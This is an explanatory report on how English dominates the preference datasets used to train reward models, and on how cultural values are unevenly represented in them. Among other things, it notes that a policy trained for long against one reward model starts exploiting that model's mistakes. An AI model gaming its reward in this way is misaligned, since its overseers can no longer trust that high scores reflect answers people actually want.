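# Language and cultural coverage gaps in preference data for reward models

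## Preference data, reward models and the meaning of coverage

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a separate model called the reward model learns to predict which answer they would pick, and developers use those predictions to train the language model, which researchers call the policy. Most publicly available comparisons are in English, yet the policies trained using them answer people in dozens of languages.

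Reward models matter most where a program cannot check the answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes preference training, which shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, from newer training on verifiable rewards, where a program can confirm, for example, the answer to a sum. A correct sum is also correct in Hindi, but the best reply to a grieving person in Ohio may not be the best reply in Uttar Pradesh.

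### One preference pair, from prompt to policy

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) contains an example that can illustrate the whole process. A user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." The developer samples two answers from a language model, which can answer the same prompt in different ways because it draws on probabilities to produce text. One answer speaks of the love and support of the user's faith, and the other says that healing takes time. Suppose an annotator picks the answer about faith. The developer now has a preference pair, made up of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer.

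In preference data, the "chosen" answer is only the one judged better than the alternatives shown, and Lambert points out that all of them may be poor. Some interfaces also ask how strongly the annotator prefers one answer, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers usually reduce this to a win or loss before training. The annotator can also be a language model, as in UltraFeedback, an English dataset that much open research relies on.

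The reward model usually starts life as a language model too. Developers add one small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of an answer into a single number, the score. To train it they use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

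The function σ, called the sigmoid, squeezes any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The training loss for a pair is the negative (natural) logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the annotator's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the reward model gives the answer about faith a score of 1.2 and the answer about healing 0.2. The difference is 1.0, the sigmoid of 1.0 is about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the annotator had picked the other answer, the same scores would have given a probability of about 0.27 and a loss of about 1.31, and training would have moved the scores closer together and eventually reversed their order. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores come to reflect whatever the annotators' choices had in common.

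The preference probability depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding five points to every answer to a prompt changes neither the probability nor the loss, so training determines how answers to the same prompt rank but not how the general level of scores compares between prompts. Unless the dataset pairs answers across languages, the loss does not directly constrain the score of an English answer relative to that of its Turkish translation.

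The usual test of a reward model also ignores score levels. *M-REWARDBENCH* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in 23 languages, counts a pair as correct when the reward model ranks the human-chosen answer above the rejected one. Pairwise accuracy is the share of correct pairs, and random guessing would score 50%.

In the last step, the policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. One annotator's choice about grief then slightly influences how the policy replies to everyone, including people who write in a language the annotator cannot read.

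### Three kinds of reward model

The model in the example is a classifier reward model, which outputs one number per answer. Some papers, including *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), call this kind "discriminative". Its source language, meaning the language of its preference data, is easy to identify because a developer trains it on a known set of pairs.

A generative reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and the answers to it, then writes a verdict, often with reasons. Developers can train one or prompt an existing model with instructions for judging. If they only prompt a model, nobody can clearly trace its preferences to a particular language, because they come from all of its training data. Generative reward models can also produce scores, but *RRC* (2026) argues that using them only as score predictors wastes their ability to compare answers side by side.

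An implicit reward model is a by-product of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy on preference pairs without building a separate reward model. DPO widens the gap in probability between chosen and rejected answers, relative to a frozen copy of the policy from before training. Lambert walks through the derivation, which ends in a formula for the reward hidden in the trained policy:

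r(answer) = β × log(probability now / probability before) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The constant β controls how closely the policy stays to its starting point during training, and the last term cancels when two answers share a prompt. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the answer about faith by 6 and lowers that of the other answer by 4, the implicit rewards are 0.6 and −0.4. The gap is 1.0, which gives the same 0.73 as before. (In real runs, both probabilities often fall, with the rejected answer's falling further.) A researcher can therefore test a DPO-trained policy on preference pairs as if it were a reward model, as Gureja and colleagues do.

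### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. The policy does not change. Rejection sampling goes further and trains the policy on the highest-scoring answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025) includes both methods, along with reinforcement learning, in its description of how reward models support training from data curation onwards.

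In reinforcement learning, the scores change the policy directly. The policy answers a prompt, the answer is scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does this by comparing several answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Four answers with scores of 1.2, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4 have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.58, so their adjusted values are roughly 1.37, 0.34, −0.34 and −1.37. Training then pushes the policy to make the first two answers more probable and the other two less probable.

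Reward models can also label data for DPO. The developer samples several answers from the policy, scores them with the reward model, and stores a high-scoring answer as chosen and a low-scoring one as rejected. No annotator sees these pairs. If the reward model was trained on English comparisons, the labels are based on those comparisons even when the answers are in another language.

How much a reward model's faults matter depends on how developers use it. If a model scored every Turkish answer two points too low, best-of-n would be unharmed, since all n answers would lose the same two points, and GRPO would subtract the error along with the average. But Lambert describes a form of rejection sampling in which the developer pools the answers to all prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones overall. This method would tend to exclude the Turkish answers from the training set.

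*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning. Benchmark accuracy in Vietnamese, for example, is therefore fairly direct evidence of how well a reward model will work for best-of-n in Vietnamese, but weaker evidence of how well it will work for reinforcement learning.

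### Four meanings of coverage

People who call a preference dataset multilingual or diverse may mean any of four properties, and a dataset can do well on one and badly on the rest.

The language of the text is the easiest kind of coverage to count, and translation makes it easy to extend. In an example of current practice, *Language Chain in Alignment* (August 2026) uses OpenAI's gpt-5-chat to translate 3,000 pairs from UltraFeedback into each target language. The resulting translated preference data keeps the content of the original prompts and answers, along with the original verdicts. Native preference data records what native speakers thought of prompts and answers written in their own language. A list of languages doesn't show whether a dataset is translated or native, so *CARE* (2025), a study of cultural awareness, marks this separately. It lists the Arabic and Japanese versions of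 OpenOrca, a common dataset, as translations, and the Chinese and Japanese parts of HelpSteer3 as native.

Coverage also depends on where the prompts come from, because people in different places ask about different things, and translating a dataset can't add questions missing from the original. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), a study of harmful content, starts its synthetic data in each language from 50 "global" prompts and 50 "local" ones about harms specific to a place or culture. Gureja and colleagues wanted the same test in 23 languages, so they machine-translated an English benchmark and removed prompts built on concepts specific to English. This makes scores comparable across languages, but the remaining questions are mostly ones that apply across languages and cultures.

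Coverage also depends on who judged the responses. Annotators differ by country, religion, age and much else, and some are language models. Translating a dataset does not change who judged it. If a language model rated an English pair in UltraFeedback, the Korean version keeps that rating of the English text, even if no Korean speaker has ever read the translation.

Whether the answers on offer differ in ways people disagree about is the easiest property to overlook. In the grief example, the annotator could express a preference for a religious reply only because one of the two answers was religious. Had both been secular, she would have picked the better-written one, and the dataset would not have recorded her preference for a religious reply. Zhang and colleagues found that sets of answers routinely lack such differences. They wrote 60 everyday prompts and sampled answers in sets of four.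 Averaged across models, only 15% of the sets contained an answer that leaned towards traditional values rather than secular and rational ones. When they instead told a single model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. The models could therefore write such answers, but ordinary sampling seldom produced them. Using more annotators, or annotators from more countries, would not have fixed the original sets.

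Two datasets show that covering many languages differs from covering many cultures. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024) trains a policy on preferences in 23 languages, but the prompts behind its synthetic data descend from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations that over-represents the Global North and the West, so the data covers something close to one culture. PRISM covers many countries in one language. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and invited them to discuss their values and local controversies with 21 language models. Every participant spoke English, and the sample still leaned White, Western and educated. PRISM's original answers are also too similar to one another, and standard training methods struggled when Zhang and colleagues tried to use them to teach models traditional values.

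### When English data can stand in for native data

Native preference data is expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) add in *Reuse Your Rewards* that developers should ideally collect new judgements periodically, because a policy trained for a long time against one reward model starts to exploit its mistakes. Few organisations will pay these costs for each of fifty languages, let alone for low-resource languages, which have little digital text and often few available annotators. Developers therefore need to know when English preference data can stand in for native data.

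The argument that a reward model trained only on English preference data can often score answers in other languages rests on two assumptions, which Wu and colleagues state. The first is that quality survives translation, so a good English answer is still good in Spanish. The second is that the reward model understands the target language, the one in which developers will use it, because its multilingual base model was trained on text in many languages. If both hold, the model should be able to score Spanish answers without any Spanish preference pairs, which researchers call cross-lingual transfer. Wu and colleagues consider the first assumption undemanding and report that transfer works on their tasks, but they grant in a footnote that people may judge answers differently across languages when cultural factors matter. *Relic* (2025), which studies Indian languages, reports that English-trained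 reward models often transfer, but also that reward models trained on high-resource languages are often unreliable on low-resource Indic ones.

The assumptions can fail separately, and each failure needs a different remedy. A reward model may process Santali (a language of eastern India with little text online) poorly, even though Santali speakers would agree with the labels on the English preference pairs. Better pretraining might fix that. So might translate-train, in which developers translate the English pairs, keep the labels and train a new reward model on the result. A model may also process Hindi well but score answers as an American annotator would, where most Hindi speakers would choose differently. Translate-train cannot help there because it keeps the disputed labels.

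The two failures also require different evidence. A translated benchmark can reveal poor comprehension, since only the language changes. Detecting disagreement between annotators in different places requires asking native speakers for their own judgments, because a translated benchmark carries over the original labels as if all annotators agreed.

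## Which languages public preference datasets contain

Developers who cannot afford native preference data usually start from pairs that others have published, and most of those are in English. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues audited five open datasets often used for DPO in *When Data Is the Algorithm* (2025). Most of the datasets were 96 to 99% English. The exception was the Tulu preference mix, a large general-purpose collection, where about 12% of the samples were in other languages, mainly French and German.

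These percentages represent very different numbers of examples because the datasets differ in size. In Tulu, 12% of the 272,898 pairs is nearly 33,000. A non-English share of 1 to 4% would be about 600 to 2,400 of the little over 60,000 prompts in UltraFeedback, and at most about 430 of the 10,681 in HelpSteer2.

### How the audit detected language

Djuhera and colleagues had a language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, label each prompt by task category, difficulty and language, among other things. The language label describes only the prompt. If someone asks in English for a birthday poem in Hindi, the pair counts as English, although the annotator compares two Hindi poems. A model may also answer a Korean prompt in English, and the pair would still count as Korean. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) told their annotators to penalise answers in the wrong language.

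A single language label also doesn't suit prompts that mix languages. *Search Arena* (2025), a dataset of votes on chatbots that search the web, reports that more than 11% of its prompts are multilingual.

Labelling errors matter most where a language is rare. If the labelling model mistook 1% of English prompts for another language, a set of 60,000 prompts that is 99% English would get about 600 false non-English labels, as many as it has real non-English prompts. Djuhera and colleagues chose Llama because earlier work had found it reliable, but that work mainly supports its judgements of difficulty and quality, and gives weaker support for its language labels. The gap between 96% and 99% English may therefore mean little, though a figure of 12% is hard to explain by labelling errors.

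A count by language also does not distinguish pairs originally written in a language from translated ones. Some of the pairs counted as English say little about what English speakers like. For example, Code-Preference-Pairs, one of the five datasets, consists entirely of programming examples in which one version of the code works and the other has bugs.

Djuhera and colleagues ignored language when they built their own mixture, UltraMix, because it had shown no significant correlation with performance after training. But they scored UltraMix and the alternatives on fourteen benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, all in English, so the scores would not show whether a mixture had made a model worse in French.

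### The main datasets side by side

Wang and colleagues compared eight general-purpose preference datasets released between April 2022 and December 2024. Only OpenAssistant was multilingual. The table adds newer datasets. A dash marks a figure missing from Wang and colleagues' comparison.

| Dataset | Year | Size | Who labelled | Languages | Non-English share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 2022 | about 170,000 pairs | people (crowdworkers) | English | none |
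| OpenAssistant | 2023 | – | people (volunteers) | several | – |
| UltraFeedback | 2023 | over 60,000 prompts | a model (GPT-4) | English, apart from strays | 1–4% |
| compar:IA | from 2024 | over 250,000 votes | people (site visitors) | mainly French | about 91% |
| Tulu preference mix | 2024 | 272,898 pairs | a model | English, some French and German | about 12% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | 40,476 samples | people (vendors' annotators) | English and 13 others | about 20% |
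| Arena-140K | 2025 | 135,634 votes | people (site visitors) | 126 language labels | about 48% |

Anthropic's HH-RLHF is the oldest of these datasets and is still in use. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked the more helpful of two responses at each step, or the more harmful one when their task was to provoke bad behaviour. The size in the table comes from *Leftover Lunch* (2023), which trained models on the data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy (the tendency of models to agree with users too readily), calls the HH-RLHF data it graded "effectively English". Only 28.7% of the comparisons it graded from Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues collected, were in English.

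Wang and colleagues' comparison lists UltraFeedback as English-only, and the audit lists it as at least 96% English. The two descriptions are compatible if the rest is stray prompts and labelling errors.

### Arena-140K

Arena-140K comes from LMArena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models' answers to their prompts. Visitors can vote for either answer, declare a tie or reject both, so there are fewer usable preference pairs than votes. The votes date from April to July 2025, and *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) still used the set as the latest public release in September 2026.

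Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) report in *MR3* that English makes up 52% of the votes, Polish 10%, Russian 7% and Chinese 5%. The remaining 26% or so, about 35,000 votes, is spread across more than 120 other labels. (Labels don't correspond exactly to languages, since Chinese has one for each script.) *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) finds 54 to 58% English across this release and an earlier one of about 100,000 votes. LMArena (2025) reports "slightly more than half", but it counted only the first vote in each session on its redesigned site, to limit the influence of visitors who vote many times.

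The figure of 126 overstates the coverage because it includes languages with very few votes. Anugraha and colleagues filtered the data to train a reward model and kept 20,440 Arena examples, roughly one vote in six or seven. Only 33 of those examples were in the 21 languages in the three lowest resource classes. If the filter removed the same share of votes from every language, the raw data would hold around 200 votes for all 21 combined, which is hardly enough to learn anything about their speakers' preferences.

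The mix of languages also depends on who visits the platform. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which describes the same platform under its earlier name, counted about 240,000 votes up to January 2024. English accounted for 77% of them, Chinese for 5%, and every other language for less than 2% each. By mid-2025 Polish had passed Chinese to become second, a ranking that would be unlikely in a dataset designed to represent the world's languages.

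The mix of languages matters because voters who write in different languages favour different models. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) grouped LMArena votes by prompt language and looked for pairs of models that the groups ranked in opposite orders. For the five pairs with the most disagreement, two different language groups, drawn at random with larger groups more likely to be picked, favoured opposite models 42 to 47% of the time. The split was usually between English and other languages. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash did much better than Opus 4 Thinking on non-English prompts, although Opus 4 Thinking was the stronger model overall.

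The data cannot show whether this difference is cultural. One model may write better Polish, or Polish users may ask for different things. Prompt language is the only clue to a voter's background in the released data, so nobody can separate these explanations by, for example, comparing Polish speakers who wrote in English with those who wrote in Polish.

### HelpSteer3-Preference

NVIDIA included multiple languages more deliberately in HelpSteer3-Preference, where 8,063 of the 40,476 samples form a multilingual part covering 13 languages. Chinese has the largest share of that part at 30.2%, followed by Korean, French and Spanish at about 10% each. Indonesian has the smallest at 2.1%, or about 170 samples. Arabic and Hindi are not included.

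The prompts in the multilingual part came from real users, not translation. Wang and colleagues took them from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users volunteered, and kept each language's share roughly the same. Because ShareGPT ends in April 2023, the 2025 dataset reflects what people asked in Korean or Vietnamese during ChatGPT's first months, when it was weaker in those languages and users may have expected less of it.

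Wang and colleagues used annotators from Translated for the multilingual samples and from Scale AI for the general, science and coding samples. Both groups used the same scale, from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Scale AI's annotators tended to give clear verdicts, and their scores peaked near −2 and 2. The multilingual scores clustered around 0, meaning that annotators saw little difference between the answers or disagreed about which was slightly better.

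Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for the milder preferences in the multilingual data, besides the possibility that speakers of languages such as Korean and French have milder opinions. Scale AI may have trained its annotators, explicitly or implicitly, to judge more strongly. Or the multilingual prompts, which are older and simpler, may have produced answers closer in quality. The second explanation is weakened by the coding prompts, which also came from ShareGPT and still drew strong preferences, although annotators may find it easier to be sure about a bug in code than a flaw in a French letter. Language, vendor and type of prompt all change together, so their effects could be separated only if both companies labelled the same prompts.

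The hedging also reduces the training data, because Wang and colleagues exclude samples with an overall score of 0, where neither answer won, from reward model training. If the multilingual part loses a larger share of its samples this way, as its score distribution suggests, it supplies less than a fifth of the pairs used to train a reward model.

### compar:IA

French made up about 1.5% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, an open collection of a million chatbot conversations, according to *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026). The French government later built its own arena, which opened in October 2024. It works much like LMArena, but with explanations for people who know little about AI. By 7 February 2026 it had gathered more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes.

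About 89% of the prompts in compar:IA are in French, 8.6% are in English, and 0.64% are in Spanish, the third most common language. These shares come from a table covering around 400,000 prompts, so they may not hold exactly for the full set or for the votes. The dataset shows that a public body can collect preferences at scale in one language other than English, from unpaid people who write their own prompts, but it has too little data in other languages to work as a multilingual dataset.

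The French state publishes the data under an open licence, but answers from proprietary models, and from some open-weight ones, may be used only for analysis and evaluation, not training. The site offers 104 models, 29 of them proprietary. If it chose models with equal probability, nearly half of all comparisons would include at least one proprietary answer. A developer training a French reward model might therefore have to discard a large part of the votes.

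Schools and universities use the site heavily, and science, technology and education account for almost a third of its topics. Termignon and colleagues plan to extend the service to other countries, starting with Denmark. Danish already ranks fourth among the site's languages, but it has only 1,240 prompts.

### Why English dominates

The imbalance starts with the prompts. Dataset builders like to use real questions, and the large public collections of these come from early users of English-language sites. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) sampled 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and compared their languages with estimates of internet users' languages from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. English made up 76.3% of the conversations, compared with 25.9% of internet users, while Chinese made up 1.8% of the conversations, compared with 19.4% of internet users. Arabic's 5.2%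 share of internet users would correspond to about 31 conversations, but the sample contained only one. Hindi and Indonesian also appeared once each. The comparison is rough because many internet users do not use chatbots, but that could not plausibly account for the shortfall in Arabic.

Some dataset builders removed the little non-English data their sources contained. HelpSteer2 also drew on ShareGPT, and its makers excluded the multilingual prompts. This was probably sensible because their annotators worked in English, but it also left everyone who reused the dataset without those prompts.

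Finding annotators is also difficult. HelpSteer3 required three to five people to judge each sample independently, so its multilingual part took at least 24,000 judgements. Giving Indonesian as many samples as Chinese would require nearly 2,300 more prompts and at least 6,800 more judgements by Indonesian speakers. HelpSteer3 also asked annotators to justify each choice in 10 to 50 English words, which excludes people who can't write in English.

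Preference data is expensive to collect. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) cites an outside estimate that Meta spent about $8 million on it for its Llama 2 models, and few developers would spend that much again to collect preference data in Tamil.

Using a language model as the annotator removes most of the cost of labelling. GPT-4 can read far more languages than any team of annotators, but the prompts it labelled for UltraFeedback were mostly English. They came from existing public collections, including FLAN, Evol-Instruct and TruthfulQA, so cheaper labels produced more English pairs. *Are You Sure?* (2024) spreads its prompts across more languages. Its 2,714 training examples include 97 each in English, Hungarian, Italian and Portuguese, but only six in Serbian and two in Tamil.

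Preference datasets that reuse older ones carry over their language imbalance. Tulu draws on more than seven earlier datasets, including UltraFeedback. Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference, two of the English-only datasets in Wang and colleagues' comparison, also combine older datasets. UltraMix takes 81% of its samples from Tulu, so the same preference pair can appear in several datasets without anyone collecting a new judgement.

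Filtering may even make coverage worse. To build UltraMix, Djuhera and colleagues first kept only the pairs in which FsfairX, an existing reward model whose training data includes HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, scored the chosen answer above the rejected one. If FsfairX scores French less reliably than English, this filter will discard good French pairs more often than good English ones, and the loss will go unnoticed in a recipe that ignores language. Whether this happened in UltraMix is unknown, but comparing the share of French before and after filtering would be an easy check.

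### What 1% of a dataset amounts to

In a dataset of 40,000 pairs, about the size of HelpSteer3-Preference, a language with a 1% share has 400 pairs to cover everything people ask about in that language. In HelpSteer2, 6.8% of prompts are requests for advice. At that rate, 27 of the 400 pairs would be about advice, and a reward model would have to learn from them how, for instance, Vietnamese speakers would like a chatbot to respond to a bereavement.

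Testing also uses up some of the pairs. If a developer sets aside a tenth of the 400 pairs, the test has 40. If the reward model gets 70% of those right, the standard error is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 40, or about 7 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 56% to 84%. The developer could not tell a mediocre reward model from a good one. Even if the developer tested on all 400 pairs, leaving none for training, the 95% interval would extend about 4.5 points either way.

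If the reward model can carry over most of what it learned from the English pairs, 400 pairs may be enough to correct the rest. But if preferences differ a great deal between languages, the other 39,600 pairs will outweigh them.

### What the leading laboratories disclose

These figures describe public data, which may not reflect what the largest AI companies use. Djuhera and colleagues noted in November 2025 that the developers of most frontier models do not publish their preference pairs. Llama 2 was an early example, since Meta released the model but LMSYS noted in 2023 that the preference data was unavailable. HH-RLHF, from 2022, remains unusual as a preference dataset that a leading laboratory published itself.

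Published work gives some hints about companies' private data. Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data. Termignon and colleagues think it likely that companies with proprietary systems collect large volumes of multilingual conversations, which smaller developers and public bodies cannot use. A company with many Hindi-speaking users could have far more Hindi preference data than all public datasets combined, or it could have many conversations but hardly any judgements of them. Outsiders cannot tell which from the public datasets and can only test how the resulting models behave in Hindi.

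## Whose preferences the datasets record

A small number of annotators produced the early preference datasets, and most of them lived in a handful of countries. Kirk and colleagues compiled what developers had disclosed about these annotators. The 28 crowdworkers who supplied most of the feedback for HH-RLHF all lived in the United States, and the annotators for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, all lived in the United Kingdom. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was an exception. Of its annotators who answered a survey, 22% lived in the Philippines, 22% in Bangladesh, and 17% in the United States. English-language data therefore doesn't necessarily come from Americans. But annotators often follow a company's written guidelines on what makes a good answer, in which case the data may barely reflect their own opinions.

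### PRISM's 75 countries

PRISM asked people for their own opinions and gave them no guidelines on what makes a good answer. Participants first filled in a survey about their background, their values and what they wanted from AI. They then had up to six conversations: two on any topic they chose, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something that divides people in their community or country. Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the site stored as a number from 1 to 100, and continued the conversation with the highest-rated model.

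The resulting dataset has 8,011 conversations with 68,371 rated answers, all from late 2023. A researcher can turn the ratings into preference pairs (four rated answers give up to six) and link each pair to the person who rated the answers.

Kirk and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website where people do paid online studies. They accepted only fluent English speakers living in the country where they were born. Prolific could match samples to the census only in the United States and the United Kingdom, and only for groups of at least 300, so the study allotted far more places to these two countries than to any other. Elsewhere, the pool of available workers limited who could take part. Every eligible worker in Africa, for example, lived in South Africa.

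Of the 1,500 participants, 42% were born in the United States or the United Kingdom, and 48% lived in one of the two. Nine countries accounted for 72% of participants, while 23 countries had one participant each. India, China and Indonesia together have more than a third of the world's people but accounted for 16 participants, none of whom reported living in those countries. Only 31 participants described themselves as Muslim. An automatic detector labelled about 99% of the text as English, and many of the passages it labelled as other languages were also English.

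Where participants came from seemed to affect which models they liked, but the evidence about Africa and Asia is weak. Mistral-7b rose seven places among participants from Africa, and llama-7b fell seven among those from Asia. Kirk and colleagues also found that random samples of 100 people produced noisy rankings. The African group had 118 members, 91 of them South African, and the Asian group had 60.

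Their experiment on who gets to choose is more convincing because it uses the larger American and British samples. They let a subgroup, such as 100 men, pick its favourite model and checked how much everyone else liked that model. When a narrow group chose, the people outside it tended to be worse off. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being an American participant's top choice from the answers shown.

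### Fifteen thousand people and 21 models

PRISM records people's opinions of the answers that models gave. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know what people would choose if the answers differed more, so they ran a separate survey before building their own dataset, Community Alignment. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts in their own language (in India, half read Hindi and half English) and picked one of four answers for each.

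Three of the answers were hand-picked to differ in values. For most prompts, two of them took opposite ends of one of two dimensions, and the third was balanced. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived these dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress autonomy and tolerance. The fourth answer was the default response of the model Llama-3.3-70B.

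The models' answers covered a narrower range of values than people's choices, which spread over all four combinations in every country. Zhang and colleagues sampled answers to the same prompts from 21 models and had GPT-4o place each answer on the two dimensions. Its placements agreed with their own labels 80 to 91% of the time. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular, self-expressive corner, and the area they covered contained the scores of only 41% of people.

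That figure probably overstates the mismatch, since it leaves out every case in which someone chose the default Llama answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time, the French 51% and Indians 35%, compared with 25% for random picking. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually leaned secular or self-expressive, which gave people two answers of that kind and only one of the opposite kind. With the default included, people's scores shift towards self-expression, although a sizeable group in each country stays on the survival side. The gap between Americans and Indians could reflect the quality of the Hindi translation as well as values.

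### When every answer takes the same stance

Similar answers to the message about loss can hide how much annotators disagree. Suppose two annotators both like good writing. The first also wants religious comfort, so she adds one point to a religious answer and takes one from a secular answer. The second does the reverse.

Suppose all four candidate answers are secular, and the writing in two of them is worth 0.8 and 0.3 points. The first annotator subtracts a point from each for being secular, scoring them −0.2 and −0.7, and the second adds a point, scoring them 1.8 and 1.3. Both score the better-written answer 0.5 points higher, so under the Bradley–Terry model each picks it with a probability of 62%, even though they disagree deeply about religion.

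*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) states formally that comparisons can identify only the parts of a reward function that affect the difference between the answers' rewards. Adding annotators from any country would only make the estimate of the 62% more precise.

If the weaker answer is replaced with a religious one that is no better written, the first annotator picks the secular answer only 18% of the time, and the second picks it 92% of the time. The data now contain the disagreement, but an ordinary classifier reward model would still lose most of it. If the annotators contribute equally, the secular answer wins 55% of comparisons, and the model learns a score gap of about 0.2. This is close to a tie and describes neither annotator. To do better, a developer also needs to know who made each choice. PRISM and Community Alignment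 include this information, but HH-RLHF does not.

### Negatively correlated sampling

Developers usually draw candidate answers independently. If a model takes a traditional line in 4% of its answers, the chance that a set of four contains at least one is 1 − 0.96⁴, or 15%, which happens to match the average that Zhang and colleagues measured. They reached 60% by asking for diverse values. Matching that with independent answers would take 23 per prompt, far more than an annotator could sensibly compare. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, did not reliably help.

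Their request for diverse values is a simple form of negatively correlated sampling, in which an answer becomes less likely if the set already contains a similar one. The model writes all the answers in one output, so the earlier answers influence the later ones. The developer then splits the output and shows the answers to an annotator as separate candidates, so each must make sense alone. Although the request names no particular values, it also raised the share of sets with a survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%.

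To test whether this helps training, Zhang and colleagues prepared three sets of answers to PRISM's prompts: independent samples from Llama, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from Llama. GPT-4o marked the answer that best fitted a target value as chosen. They then trained models on each dataset and had GPT-4o compare the trained models with the originals. The table gives the win rates for the smaller of two Llama models after supervised training followed by DPO. If training had no effect, the win rate would be about 50%.

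| Target value | Llama, independent | 21 models, independent | Llama, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

One model told to vary its answers was more useful here than 21 models sampled in the ordinary way. The gains were smaller when the researchers put examples in the prompt instead of training. In one case, steering the small model towards survival values, the new answers worked worse (43%) than PRISM's (49%).

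The experiment isolates the effect of the candidate answers well, because the same judge labelled the data and scored the results. However, it provides little evidence about human preferences, since no person chose between these answers. It also did not test a classifier reward model, because DPO has only an implicit reward model and GPT-4o supplied the reward in the reinforcement learning runs. By the argument above, a classifier trained on more varied pairs should benefit too.

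### The Community Alignment dataset

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues then used the method to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 human annotators, with 66% of the comparisons in languages other than English. India had the most annotators (1,192), followed by Brazil (703), the United States (672), Italy (531) and France (505). At the first turn, annotators saw three negatively correlated answers and one default answer, all from Llama-3.3-70B. At later turns, they saw four negatively correlated answers. They were instructed to rely on their own opinions and ignore what the company might value.

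In this dataset, at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Most preference datasets have one judgement per prompt, so nobody can tell whether an unusual choice reflects a different taste or a mistake. Ten judgements are enough to show that people disagree, but not to measure by how much. If five of ten people prefer an answer, the standard error of that share is about 16 percentage points. The median annotator contributed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. Annotators explained their choice in 44% of comparisons.

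The prompts judged by many annotators are not those on which countries are most likely to disagree, because Zhang and colleagues generated them with Llama and instructed it to avoid politics, health and human rights, among other subjects. Annotators could raise these subjects in their own prompts, but usually only one person judged the answers. Llama also wrote every candidate answer, so the range of values is limited to what one American company's model produces when prompted for diverse answers.

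The annotators are a narrower group than the survey's participants. The instructions and written explanations were in English, so all the annotators needed to know some, and the Hindi data leaves out Hindi speakers who know none. In India, 69% were men, 74% were under 35 and about 82% had completed a degree or other post-secondary course. People over 55 struggled with the software and often needed help by video call. A second round of recruitment and a balanced subset of 2,215 people corrected much of the skew in age, gender and ethnicity, but not in education.

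### Fluency without local values

Many countries now sponsor language models for their own languages. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models also reflect local values in India. It compared six models built for Indian users, including Sarvam-M and the Hindi model Nanda, with six global ones, including GPT-4o and models from the Llama and Gemma families.

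To compare the values of Indian and global models, researchers placed each model on the Inglehart–Welzel map and asked it 94 questions from international Pew surveys on which Indian and American opinion differ. For everyday practices, they used multiple-choice questions about customs and short scenes about etiquette, such as whether a dinner guest may eat with her left hand. The Indian models were no closer to Indian norms than the global ones. On values, an average American respondent's answers were closer to Indian opinion than those of any Indian model. Some Indian models were even further from Indian norms than the global models they were built on, and prompting the Indian models to answer as Indians barely helped.

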